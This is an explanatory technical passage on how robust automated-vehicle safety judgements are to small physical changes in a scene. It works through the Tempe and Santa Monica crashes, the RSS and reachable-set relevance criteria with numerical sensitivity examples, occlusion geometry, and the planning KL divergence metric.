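# Robustness of safety-relevant judgements to small physical changes in a scene

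## What a safety judgement depends on, and what it means for it to be stable

In an automated vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes. To drive safely, it must continually judge what the people and vehicles around it may do and whether they matter. It might judge that the cyclist ahead may cut across, that the van at the kerb will probably stay where it is, and that the people on the far pavement do not matter for now. Each of these safety-relevant judgements is robust if it stays the same when the scene is slightly rearranged. For example, a car may stand thirty centimetres further from the kerb, at an angle, or next to a traffic cone. Nobody can test every such arrangement, so a good result in one scene is useful only if it carries over to similar scenes. Robots that work beside people raise the same problem.

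"Judgement" here means a discrete output of the software, such as relevant or irrelevant, or stop or go. The term does not imply that the software thinks. The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose judgements are being examined.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Vehicle data from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 show the steps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the data and reconstructed the crash. According to the NTSB, a Volvo SUV running experimental driving software from Uber was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road away from any crosswalk. The human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

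The software followed a common pattern, which *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) divides into Sense, Plan and Act. Lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras scan the surroundings. Perception software turns their data into a list of detected objects, each with a position, size, speed and class. The software then predicts where each object will go. The planner compares those predictions with the vehicle's own route and sets a path and a speed, and the actuators carry them out. Some planners work directly from the sensor data, but the system must still determine four things: whether something is there, what it is, whether it matters, and whether to stop or go. In Tempe, the software determined them as follows.

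| Seconds before impact | What is it? | Where will it go? | Does it matter, and what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction | not on the SUV's path; drive on |
| 5.2 | "other" (unknown object) | nowhere, static | not on the path; drive on |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left | not on the path; drive on |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left | not on the path; drive on |
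| 1.5 | "other" | nowhere, static | partly on the path; steer round it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the SUV's lane | emergency; software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | into the SUV's lane | alarm and gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early, and the software tracked her until the crash. The failure came at a later step. Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the tracking history, and with it the evidence that something was moving across the road. Instability at one step does not always carry over to the next. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the class alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", while the judgement stayed "not on the path". A stable final judgement is therefore weak evidence that the earlier steps were stable or correct.

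### What counts as a small change

A perturbation is a controlled change to a scene, such as moving, turning, adding or removing an object. Much of the older research on robustness altered images instead. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) mentions experiments in which changing a single pixel fooled a vision algorithm. Noise of that kind doesn't change the street, so the right decision stays the same. Rain or fog degrades everything the sensors receive at once. A physical perturbation instead changes selected parts of the street itself. This may change the right decision, so someone has to work out whether it did.

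Changing a scene without changing its meaning is more feasible when the input is a list of objects. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun et al., 2022), a Google and Waymo benchmark for trajectory-prediction software, compares such scenes to sentences because both consist of discrete parts, and an editor can remove one and be fairly sure that the meaning is unchanged. Pixel noise is easier to apply, but it cannot test whether a model ignores an object it should ignore.

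A "small" change can be measured in centimetres, degrees or number of objects, and changes in different units can be compared only by their consequences. Suppose a planner needs 50 cm of side clearance and a parked car leaves it 60 cm. Moving the car 10 cm towards the lane uses up the spare clearance. Turning it 3 degrees about its centre can do the same, because if the car is 4.5 m long, the front corner swings nearly 12 cm sideways. Moving the car 10 m away from the road doesn't reduce the clearance. Adding a traffic cone has no natural size in centimetres or degrees, because the cone is either present or absent.

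Two definitions follow. Write $J(s)$ for the system's judgement of a scene $s$, and $s+\delta$ for the scene after a perturbation $\delta$. A flip is a change in the judgement, $J(s+\delta) \neq J(s)$. The margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces one:

$$m_J(s) = \min\{\|\delta\| : J(s+\delta) \neq J(s)\}$$

The correct judgement, $T(s)$, also has a margin, and the two margins can differ. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines this margin for image classifiers as the smallest change that makes a human assign a different label. The paper also proves that finding a distance measure $\|\delta\|$ that always puts inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. For a street, this means that no single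 radius, in metres or any other unit, separates the harmless changes from the harmful ones in every scene.

### Three meanings of "relevant"

The third question in the chain, whether an object matters, has at least three meanings in the literature.

Mori and colleagues define action-based relevance by what the ego vehicle could safely do. An object is irrelevant if it does not limit the set of safe actions, even under worst-case assumptions: the other driver may brake or swerve as hard as physics allows, and the ego vehicle may do anything during its own reaction time. The definition assumes only that the planner meets minimum requirements on its behaviour, and formal criteria can translate it into distances and speeds. Mori and colleagues developed it for highway collisions. Applied to the Tempe crash, it would very likely have marked the woman as relevant from the first detection, since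 someone in the next lane can step into the vehicle's lane. The Uber software checked only whether her predicted path crossed the SUV's.

Roelofs and colleagues instead asked people whether an object would influence a human driver. Five labellers watched each 20-second scene from a large Waymo dataset, with instructions to include an object when in doubt, and a road user counted as a causal agent if at least one of them marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene qualified. Of the causal agents, 24% were marked by only one labeller, so the boundary of the category is unclear. The instructions also excluded chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, labellers had to mark only the car directly in front of the ego vehicle, although the first car's braking would eventually affect the ego vehicle.

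The remaining sense concerns one specific planner. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) counts an object as relevant if deleting it changes that planner's intended speed or path by more than the noise floor, the variation that occurs anyway. This removal-based relevance describes what a system does, not what it should do. The paper lists several rival definitions from earlier work, including objects whose missed detection could cause a collision and objects that make a human driver stop or change lane, so two papers can easily use "relevance" to mean different things.

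A parked car can be relevant to safety in one sense but not in another. Suppose it stands at the kerb of a quiet street, a metre clear of the ego vehicle's path. It limits the safe actions, because the ego vehicle can't swerve to that side and the parked car's driver may pull out. A human driver would probably hold speed and lane, and a labeller might leave the car unmarked. Deleting the car may not affect a simple planner that follows the lane centre, but it may change a learned planner's output, perhaps because parked cars marked the edge of the road in its training data. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that some prediction models infer the drivable area from other vehicles in this way, even though the map is among their inputs. The car is therefore relevant in the first sense and probably not in the second, while its relevance in the third depends on which planner is running.

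Such disagreement is not always a fault. An object can rule out options that the planner was never going to use, in which case deleting it should not change the plan. It is more worrying when the plan depends on an object that cannot physically affect the right decision. This is spurious reliance, and removal-based relevance alone cannot distinguish it from a sound reaction. Action-based relevance is the better measure of which objects ought to matter, but its worst-case assumptions make it include many objects that will never have an effect.

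### The two demands of stability

A judgement is stable if it stays the same when nothing important has changed (if $T(s+\delta) = T(s)$, then $J(s+\delta) = J(s)$) and changes when something important has (if $T(s+\delta) \neq T(s)$, then $J(s+\delta) \neq J(s)$). Both conditions assume that the judgement of the original scene was right, since a system that is wrong about that scene can meet the first condition by staying wrong.

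Most robustness testing checks only whether a judgement stays the same under small physical changes that don't affect safety. A system that never reacts to anything passes such a test perfectly, as does one that always brakes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that image classifiers are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to changes that are relevant. Tramèr and colleagues then found that correcting one fault can worsen the other. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep its correct answer when any pixels were altered by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images by hand within that limit, aiming to make people see a different digit. The classifier agreed with human readers on 12% of these altered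 images, about what guessing would achieve. The guarantee held, but its radius was larger than the true margin, so the classifier could keep its original answer after the correct one had changed. The percentages should not be applied to traffic, which is very different from handwritten digits, but the mechanism does carry over. Any method that enforces insensitivity within a fixed radius will suppress correct reactions wherever the true margin is smaller than that radius.

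Uber's engineers had made the same trade-off by hand. Their software withheld braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because the engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. This rule keeps the vehicle's behaviour stable when a false detection disappears within the second. But at the speeds in the NTSB's record, the SUV travelled nearly 19 metres towards a real obstacle during that delay. The design relied on the human operator to intervene in the meantime.

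A system can also fail both demands at once, ignoring a change that matters and reacting to one that does not. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited a roadworks scene in a driving simulator to test their own learned planner. When they moved the roadworks from the ego vehicle's lane into the opposite one, the planner still swerved. When they removed only the cones and left the warning sign in front of them standing in the lane, the planner stopped avoiding the obstacle and drove towards it. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that both failures can occur but not how often.

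### How an irrelevant object comes to matter

Marko and colleagues call any division of the surroundings into a relevant and a non-relevant part "inherently wrong", since anything physically possible can happen on a road. They add that engineers need the division anyway, because a specification has to be finite. The practical question is then how an object on the irrelevant side gets across. There are four routes:

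- it crosses a real safety boundary;
- other objects change its role;
- it disturbs the perception of something else;
- a rule or a learned model responds to it wrongly.

The simplest reason for a safety judgement to change is that the scene has crossed a real boundary. If a parked car with 60 cm of clearance rolls 15 cm towards the lane, and the ego vehicle now has to slow down or move over, a system that doesn't change its judgement is at fault.

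An object's role can also change when the object itself does not. An oncoming car in its own lane needs no response until a delivery van blocks the ego vehicle's side of the road and the way round leads through the oncoming lane. Roelofs and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which one object hides the effect of another. Two pedestrians block the car's path, and the car still has to wait if either one is removed, so deleting objects one at a time makes both seem irrelevant. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out a related weakness in their own benchmark. People marked the relevant road users individually, but the test removes the unmarked ones in groups, and a group can have an effect that no member has alone. Some of the changed predictions that the benchmark counts against a model may therefore be justified.

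An ordinary stopped car can be dangerous because it disturbs perception. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo vehicle was passing a line of stopped traffic near a school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old got out of the fifth car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. The child reported minor injuries. The SUV was not in the Waymo's way and, as far as the accounts go, did nothing, but it hid the child. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the vehicle detected the child as they began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to below 6 mph before contact. In the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

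That comparison takes the vehicle's approach as given and begins when the child appears. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA asks whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution in the seconds before, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. In the terms used above, the question is whether the SUV should already have counted as relevant while nobody was visible behind it. (NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB describes it as standing in the queue.) Treating such a vehicle as relevant is not an error, since it would be wrong to assume that the hidden space behind it is empty.

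Only a wrong response by a rule or a model is an error in itself. One example is the planner that swerved for roadworks in the opposite lane. Another would be a hand-written rule that brakes for every object inside a fixed corridor, including the tip of a hedge. Marko and colleagues warn that objects people consider unimportant may be very important to an automated system, particularly one with machine-learned parts. If so, human intuition is a poor guide to which perturbations to try.

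A small physical change can affect a safety judgement in different ways that can look identical from outside the vehicle. If a parked car moves 20 cm and the ego vehicle stops, the clearance may have become too small, the parked car may now hide the mouth of a driveway, or the planner may have learned to stop for that arrangement of shapes. Distinguishing these causes requires the system's timestamped intermediate outputs (the object list, the predicted paths and the plan). Investigators published that record for Tempe, but the public accounts of Santa Monica so far contain little more than the speeds.

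## Relevance computed from distances, speeds and lines of sight

Some automated vehicles and test procedures use a formula rather than a trained model to decide whether an object matters. The formula takes positions, speeds and sizes from the object list and returns a yes, a no or a score. Engineers can therefore trace each reversal in the judgement to an input and calculate in advance the smallest change that would cause it.

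### From a driving duty to a distance

Mori and colleagues derive their action-based criteria from driving duties, because traffic law regulates behaviour in far more detail than it does perception. On a motorway, for example, German law requires a driver to be able to stop behind the car in front if it suddenly brakes. This duty is one of the minimum requirements on the planner, so any car that could make the duty apply is relevant.

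The calculation turns the worst-case assumptions into motion. During its reaction time, the ego vehicle accelerates towards the car in front as hard as tyre friction allows. After that it brakes at a rate that its specification guarantees. The car in front brakes at the friction limit from the start. Once both have stopped, the car in front is irrelevant if there is still a gap between them:

$$d_0 - s_1 - s_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_{\max}} - v_1 t_r - \frac{1}{2}a_{\max}t_r^2 - \frac{(v_1 + a_{\max}t_r)^2}{2a_b} > 0$$

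Here $d_0$ is the distance between the vehicles' centres, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their radii, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other car. The reaction time $t_r$ is 1.5 s, the friction limit $a_{\max}$ is 10 m/s² and the guaranteed braking $a_b$ is 7 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the ego vehicle needs 128.75 m to stop and the other car needs 20 m. The car in front is therefore relevant at any gap up to 108.75 m.

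Similar tests cover merging, head-on approaches and cars behind, which the ego vehicle must not obstruct by braking unnecessarily. An object is relevant if it fails any test that applies to it. The method uses no lane data. It measures along the straight line between the two vehicles and treats each as a disc that can accelerate equally well in every direction. Because of these simplifications, it tends to mark too many objects as relevant rather than too few. In recorded German motorway traffic, cars in front were relevant at up to about 250 m, and objects in other situations at up to 400 m, on road segments only about 420 m long.

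### The safe-distance formula

A better-known formula has the same structure but milder assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules meant to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They argue that driving becomes impossible if the driver has to allow for the extreme worst case, so RSS allows only for what others may reasonably do. The minimum safe gap to a car in front is

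$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car (here the ego vehicle), $v_f$ the speed of the front car, $\rho$ the response time, $a$ the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time, $b$ the braking it must then achieve, and $B$ the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

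Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 1$ s, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ m/s². The rear car then needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the safe gap is 56.5 m. This is about half the distance from the previous calculation, and the whole difference comes from the assumed reaction time and accelerations.

RSS is a rule for driving, but its safe distance can also be used to choose which objects count in a perception test. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the RSS definitions to mark collision-relevant zones and penalises a detector for each relevant object it misses.

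At 57 m ahead, the front car is half a metre outside the safe gap. If perception estimates its speed as 19.5 m/s instead of 20, its calculated stopping distance shrinks to 23.8 m and the safe gap grows to 57.7 m. The car is then classed as inside the gap, although nothing on the road has changed.

Differentiating the formula shows how strongly each input affects the result. The last column gives the smallest error in each input that changes the outcome in this case when the other inputs are correct.

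| Input | Change in safe gap per unit | Value in this scene | Error that flips the judgement at 57 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front car's speed $v_f$ | $-v_f/B$ | −2.5 m per m/s | 0.20 m/s too low |
| Own speed $v_r$ | $\rho + (v_r+\rho a)/b$ | 6.5 m per m/s | 0.08 m/s too high |
| Response time $\rho$ | $v_r + a\rho + a(v_r+\rho a)/b$ | 33 m per s | 0.015 s too long |
| Acceleration while responding $a$ | $\rho^2/2 + \rho(v_r+\rho a)/b$ | 6 m per m/s² | 0.08 m/s² too high |
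| Own braking $b$ | $-(v_r+\rho a)^2/(2b^2)$ | −15.1 m per m/s² | 0.03 m/s² too low |
| Front car's braking $B$ | $v_f^2/(2B^2)$ | 3.1 m per m/s² | 0.16 m/s² too high |

An error in the measured gap counts one for one, so a reading half a metre too short also flips the judgement.

An input with a smaller coefficient can cause more trouble if it is much harder to measure. A vehicle can measure its own speed directly, but it has to infer another car's speed from outside. An own-speed error of 0.1 m/s shifts the boundary by 0.65 m, while an error of 0.5 m/s in the front car's speed shifts it by about 1.2 m. If the sensor measures relative speed and software adds the vehicle's own speed to obtain $v_f$, an own-speed error affects both speeds and partly cancels, leaving a boundary shift of 4 m per m/s of error.

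Software usually treats the response time and the acceleration limits as constants, so an error in them shifts the boundary in every scene but does not make a judgement flicker from one moment to the next. If a wet road reduces the ego vehicle's achievable braking from 4 to 3.5 m/s², the safe gap should grow by 8.6 m, far more than a typical speed error would add. The most likely causes of flicker are therefore the front car's estimated speed and distance, and the most important constant to get right is the ego vehicle's assumed braking.

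Both speed coefficients also grow with speed. At 36 m/s (130 km/h), an error of 1 m/s in the front car's speed moves the boundary by about 4.5 m, and the same error in the ego vehicle's speed moves it by about 10.5 m. All these figures are for small changes around one scene, whereas global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs together over their whole ranges.

RSS has a buffer against brief errors. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$ for the whole response time, and it must brake only if the situation is still dangerous afterwards. With a response time of 1 s, a speed error that lasts no more than half a second flips the judgement but does not require braking.

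### Where a tiny change produces a large jump

So far the boundary has moved smoothly with the inputs, but it jumps wherever the method switches formulas. RSS switches formulas when the other car's velocity changes sign. For two cars driving towards each other, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances, because both have to stop. With the parameters above and both cars at 20 m/s, the gap is 163 m, compared with 56.5 m when they drive in the same direction.

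The jump appears when the other car is almost stationary. The required gap to a stopped car is 81.5 m. If the car's estimated speed is negligible but towards the ego vehicle, the second formula applies. It includes 1 s of acceleration by the other car before it brakes, which increases the gap to 83 m. Sensor noise can therefore move the boundary by 1.5 m when the measured speed is close to zero.

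The same switch has a much larger effect in the criteria of Mori and colleagues. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a nearly stationary car at 20 m/s. If the car is estimated to be moving slowly away, the first test applies and the car is relevant up to about 129 m. If it is estimated to be moving slowly closer, the head-on test applies, which assumes that the other car accelerates towards the ego vehicle at 10 m/s² until the ego vehicle has stopped. That takes 6.5 s and adds 211 m, which moves the boundary to about 340 m. (The published formula does not square this time, but the equations of motion require it.) An error of 0.1 m/s in the estimated speed can therefore make a stopped car 200 m ahead relevant or irrelevant, depending on the sign of the error. The jump is small in RSS because the oncoming car has to brake after its response time.

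Turning a moving car slightly can also have a large effect. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the road and across it. Two cars side by side with no sideways movement need 0.25 m between them, plus a small allowance for normal wandering, assuming a response time of 1 s, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s². If the neighbouring car, travelling at 20 m/s, turns one degree towards the ego vehicle, it gains a sideways speed of 0.35 m/s and the required distance rises to 0.76 m, plus the same allowance. An error of one degree in its estimated direction of travel has the same effect on the calculation.

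### Zones that include steering

The safe-distance formula assumes that the front car brakes in its lane, so a car that swerves instead can hit the ego vehicle even when the gap is safe by the formula. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) includes steering by working backwards from a collision to find every combination of relative position, relative heading and the two speeds from which the vehicles could collide before the ego vehicle stops. The calculation assumes that both drivers steer into the collision and that the other driver chooses the acceleration that does most to cause it. These combinations form a reachable-set zone, and any object inside it counts as safety-critical.

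A zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. A test of perception needs a complete zone, because errors on a dangerous object left out of the zone would not count. If the zone is complete but not sound, the test is only stricter than necessary. Solving the equations on a grid of 7.2 million points took 228 seconds, and looking up an object afterwards took 4.5 milliseconds.

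Topan and colleagues applied the zone to "ghosts", vehicles that a detector reports although nothing is there. They counted a ghost as safety-critical if the ego vehicle might hit it despite braking at 3.5 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, because braking harder to avoid it could cause a rear-end collision. For comparison, they drew a circle whose radius was the stopping distance plus an allowance for vehicle size. Of the 4,644 ghosts that the detector produced on their test data, the circle marked 305 as safety-critical and the zone only 35, but 13 of those 35 lay outside the circle. A large, simple region can still miss objects that a more careful calculation includes.

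Much of the difference comes from heading. A car can't move sideways, so the direction it points in limits where it can go. In one scene, a stationary ghost inside the circle stood off to one side, facing roughly towards oncoming traffic, and could not have reached the ego vehicle in time. In another, a stationary ghost outside the circle pointed straight at the ego vehicle's path and could have reached it. Turning a parked car on the spot can therefore change whether it counts as relevant under this method, but not under the circle method. The grid stores 20 relative headings, about 18 degrees apart if they cover all 360 degrees, so the effect of turning a car by 3 degrees depends on interpolation between stored values.

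The claim of completeness holds only if the other vehicle accelerates or brakes at no more than 4.5 m/s² and steers by no more than 10 degrees, and the planner reacts within half a second. An emergency stop exceeds the 4.5 m/s² limit. The calculation also leaves hidden objects to a separate part of the perception system.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also criticizes the assumption that both vehicles seek a collision. In its example, another vehicle cuts in dangerously and the perception system tracks it correctly, making its only error on a distant cyclist. A risk measure built on that assumption rates the scene as high-risk because of the vehicle that cuts in, although the error hardly matters.

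Researchers have tried to shrink the zones by adding information. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a follow-up to the original work, splits the zone by manoeuvre. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a method by Lyssenko and colleagues that assumes the ego vehicle stays in its lane and uses a map to calculate where it can go. Both approaches leave out more harmless objects, but they add an input, the manoeuvre or the map, and an error in that input makes the zone wrong.

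### Scores instead of yes or no

A graded score might seem to avoid flips, since an object could gain or lose importance gradually. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object three scores between 0 and 1. They depend on its present distance, on how close it will pass if both vehicles keep their velocities, and on how soon it will do so. Each score has the form

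$$\kappa = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x^2}{Z^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the distance or time in question and $Z$ is a cut-off beyond which the score is zero. The combined weight is $1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$, so it reaches 1 as soon as any one score does.

The distance score changes smoothly. With a cut-off of 30 m, an object at 29 m scores 0.07 and an object at 31 m scores 0. The other two scores depend on relative velocity and can jump. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car 25 m ahead at the same velocity. The time until they meet is undefined, so the method sets both velocity-based scores to zero, and the weight is 0.31. If the ego vehicle is closing in at 0.1 m/s, the projected passing distance is zero, so its score and the weight are both 1, although the vehicles would take 250 seconds to meet. If the car in front is pulling away at 0.1 m/s, the weight is again 0.31.

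This case is common, since cars often follow each other at nearly equal speeds. The method handles missing data more cautiously, setting both velocity-based scores to 1 when an object's velocity is unavailable.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to compare detectors, not to control braking, so a jump of this kind changes how much a missed car counts against a detector. They ranked nine detectors under 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the true position, 567 combinations produced a different ranking from the standard accuracy measure. With a tolerance of 4 m, 1,425 did. The choice of cut-offs therefore influences which detector comes out best. Scores also only postpone the yes-or-no decision, because a planner that uses them still needs a threshold for braking.

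### When one object makes another relevant

The distance tests and reachable-set zones consider the ego vehicle and one other object at a time. Topan and colleagues defend this as cautious, since a third vehicle can only prevent a collision between the other two. This is a good argument when judging whether two vehicles could collide, but it is weaker for action-based relevance, because a third object can change what the ego vehicle has to do.

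Storms, Mori and Peters (2023), in *SURE-Val*, extended the motorway criteria to city streets, where a vehicle must sometimes use the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. A further test applies when an oncoming car is far enough away to pass the ordinary head-on test but a stationary obstacle stands between it and the ego vehicle. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), the motorway values make such an obstacle relevant from about 92 m. The method models the ego vehicle braking during its reaction time, moving across, accelerating past the obstacle and moving back. It then checks whether the ego vehicle could still stop before the oncoming car reaches it.

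The distances become very large because the guaranteed acceleration is only 0.5 m/s², and the method uses this value for sideways movement too. If the ego vehicle has to shift by 2 m, each lane change takes 4 s. The two lane changes and the reaction time add up to 9.5 s, not counting the time needed to drive past the obstacle. In that time, an oncoming car that accelerates at 10 m/s² throughout covers 451 m more than it would at constant speed. Storms and colleagues report relevance distances in the hundreds of metres, well beyond the range in which typical datasets label objects.

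A delivery van that blocks the ego vehicle's side of the road can therefore make an oncoming car relevant from several hundred metres away. No ordinary car can sustain the assumed acceleration, so the exact distance is unrealistic. But the oncoming car's relevance does depend on the van, and a test that moves only the oncoming car would miss this. The published conditions also don't require the obstacle to block the ego vehicle's lane, because the method has no lane data, so a harmlessly parked car could trigger the same calculation.

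RSS can produce a similar change with less extreme numbers, because a car that pulls out no longer has a safe sideways distance from the oncoming car, and the result then depends on the gap along the road.

An object can also become relevant by hiding another, like the SUV in Santa Monica. In a simple example, the ego vehicle's sensor is at the origin and points straight ahead along the road. The corner of a parked van is 20 m ahead and 2.0 m to the side, and a pedestrian stands behind the van, 25 m ahead and 2.2 m to the side. At the pedestrian's distance, the line of sight past the corner is 2.0 × 25/20 = 2.5 m to the side. The pedestrian is closer to the road than that, so the sensor can see them. If the van is half a metre closer to the vehicle's path, with its corner at 1.5 m, the line of sight is only 1.9 m to the side at that distance, and the van hides the pedestrian. The pedestrian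 becomes hidden when the corner is 1.76 m to the side, so moving the van 24 cm towards the vehicle's path is enough to hide them.

The consequence depends on when the pedestrian comes into view. If the corner is $y_c$ to the side, and the pedestrian stands $y_p$ to the side and $g$ metres beyond the corner, the sensor first sees the pedestrian at a distance of

$$D = \frac{g\,y_p}{y_p - y_c}$$

$D$ is 55 m with the van in its original position and 15.7 m with the van half a metre closer to the vehicle's path. An ego vehicle that is driving at 10 m/s, reacts in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out on first coming into view, the vehicle can stop in time in the first arrangement but not in the second. The formula's denominator makes $D$ extremely sensitive to small shifts when the corner and the pedestrian are almost equally far to the side. With the corner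 at 2.0 m, moving the van by one centimetre changes $D$ by nearly 3 m.

A criterion that works only on detected objects cannot account for this, because the hidden pedestrian is not on the object list. Ceccarelli and Montecchi explicitly limit their scores to objects within the line of sight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a general rule to take care where visibility is limited. One way to apply such a rule is to assume that somebody is in the hidden area. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) places imaginary pedestrians and vehicles ("phantom agents") at relevant hidden points and plans for them as if they were real.

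With a phantom pedestrian in the place described above, the ego vehicle would have to slow from 10 m/s to about 7.9 m/s, the speed at which it can stop within 15.7 m. The van then affects the vehicle's speed whether or not anyone is behind it. The judgement also becomes more stable, because it no longer depends on when a real pedestrian appears. However, the vehicle also slows down for many empty spaces.

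### What caution costs

Assuming worse behaviour from other road users makes every criterion in this section safer, but each criterion then excludes fewer objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the extreme case in RSS, where the front car might brake infinitely hard and the ego vehicle must therefore treat every car in front as stationary. In the worked example, the safe gap would rise from 56.5 m to 81.5 m, and normal traffic flow would be impossible. They conclude that regulators should set the parameters, because the values determine what drivers may reasonably expect of one another.

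Storms and colleagues found that their urban criteria excluded only 10% of the objects in a region from 20 m behind the ego vehicle to 80 m ahead, and 50 m to either side. Removing those objects did not measurably worsen the forecasts of a motion-prediction network, which supports excluding them. The test left out the passing scenario because the dataset does not record whether a driver intends to pass an obstacle. Including that scenario could only have lowered the share of objects excluded. However, the region covers only the area near the vehicle, where most objects can be expected to matter, so the criteria might exclude a larger share farther away.

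A filter that keeps 90% of nearby objects does little to reduce the load on a perception system or a planner. But it gives a test engineer a defensible list of objects that perception must not miss, which is the use Mori and colleagues intended.

A more selective filter carries more risk. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first checks whether two vehicles could overlap within the next five seconds. It assumes their acceleration stays between −3 and 2 m/s², because a physical limit of 10 m/s² would flag nearly every object as a collision risk. But Mori and colleagues cite emergency braking of at least 7 m/s² even on wet roads, so the narrower range can exclude a car that becomes dangerous by braking hard.

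Stricter assumptions move the boundary outwards without removing it, and can make it more sensitive. In the RSS example, an extra 0.1 s of response time adds 3.3 m to the safe gap. With the parameters of Mori and colleagues, the same delay adds about 8.5 m, because the ego vehicle may be accelerating at 10 m/s² during that time. A flip at the outer boundary is usually less serious, since an object that barely fails a worst-case test is unlikely to cause harm in the next few seconds.

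If designers know how large the measurement errors can be, they can add a buffer to the safe gap. In the RSS example, suppose the measured gap is never wrong by more than 1 m and the front car's measured speed is never wrong by more than 0.5 m/s. Adding 2.3 m to the safe gap then prevents these errors from making a dangerous car look safe. The buffer also makes the ego vehicle respond to some cars that are far enough away, and it does not protect against a car that perception has not detected.

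## Relevance measured by removing an object and watching the plan

To measure removal-based relevance, a tester deletes an object from the object list, reruns the planner and compares the two plans. Unlike the geometric criteria, this method doesn't rely on assumptions about braking rates and reaction times, but it does require a measure of the difference between plans and a threshold above which the object counts as relevant.

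### Planning KL divergence

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced such a measure to grade object detectors by how much their errors affect driving. The planner is a neural network that divides the area around the ego vehicle into squares 30 cm wide and gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each square at a series of moments over the next four seconds. It learned these probabilities from 1.2 million recorded trajectories in nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

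The planning KL divergence (PKL) compares the probabilities that the planner produces from the true object list, $o^*$, with those it produces from another list, $o$:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta}\sum_{x} p_\Delta(x\mid o^*)\,\log\frac{p_\Delta(x\mid o^*)}{p_\Delta(x\mid o)}$$

Here $\Delta$ runs over the future moments and $x$ over the squares. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when both lists lead to the same plan. To score a single object, the tester deletes it from the true list and uses the shortened list as $o$.

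Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing, and the planner considers only two positions for the ego vehicle three seconds from now. It assigns a probability of 80% to the position before the crossing and 20% to the one past it. If deleting the pedestrian changes these probabilities to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36. If it changes them only to 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.007.

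The formula covers only the ego vehicle, although Philion and colleagues start from the movements of everyone in the scene. They assume that nobody receives new information during the four seconds, so nobody reacts to anyone else's movements. The terms for the other road users are then the same with either list and cancel out. PKL therefore does not measure whether another driver would have to brake because of the ego vehicle's mistake.

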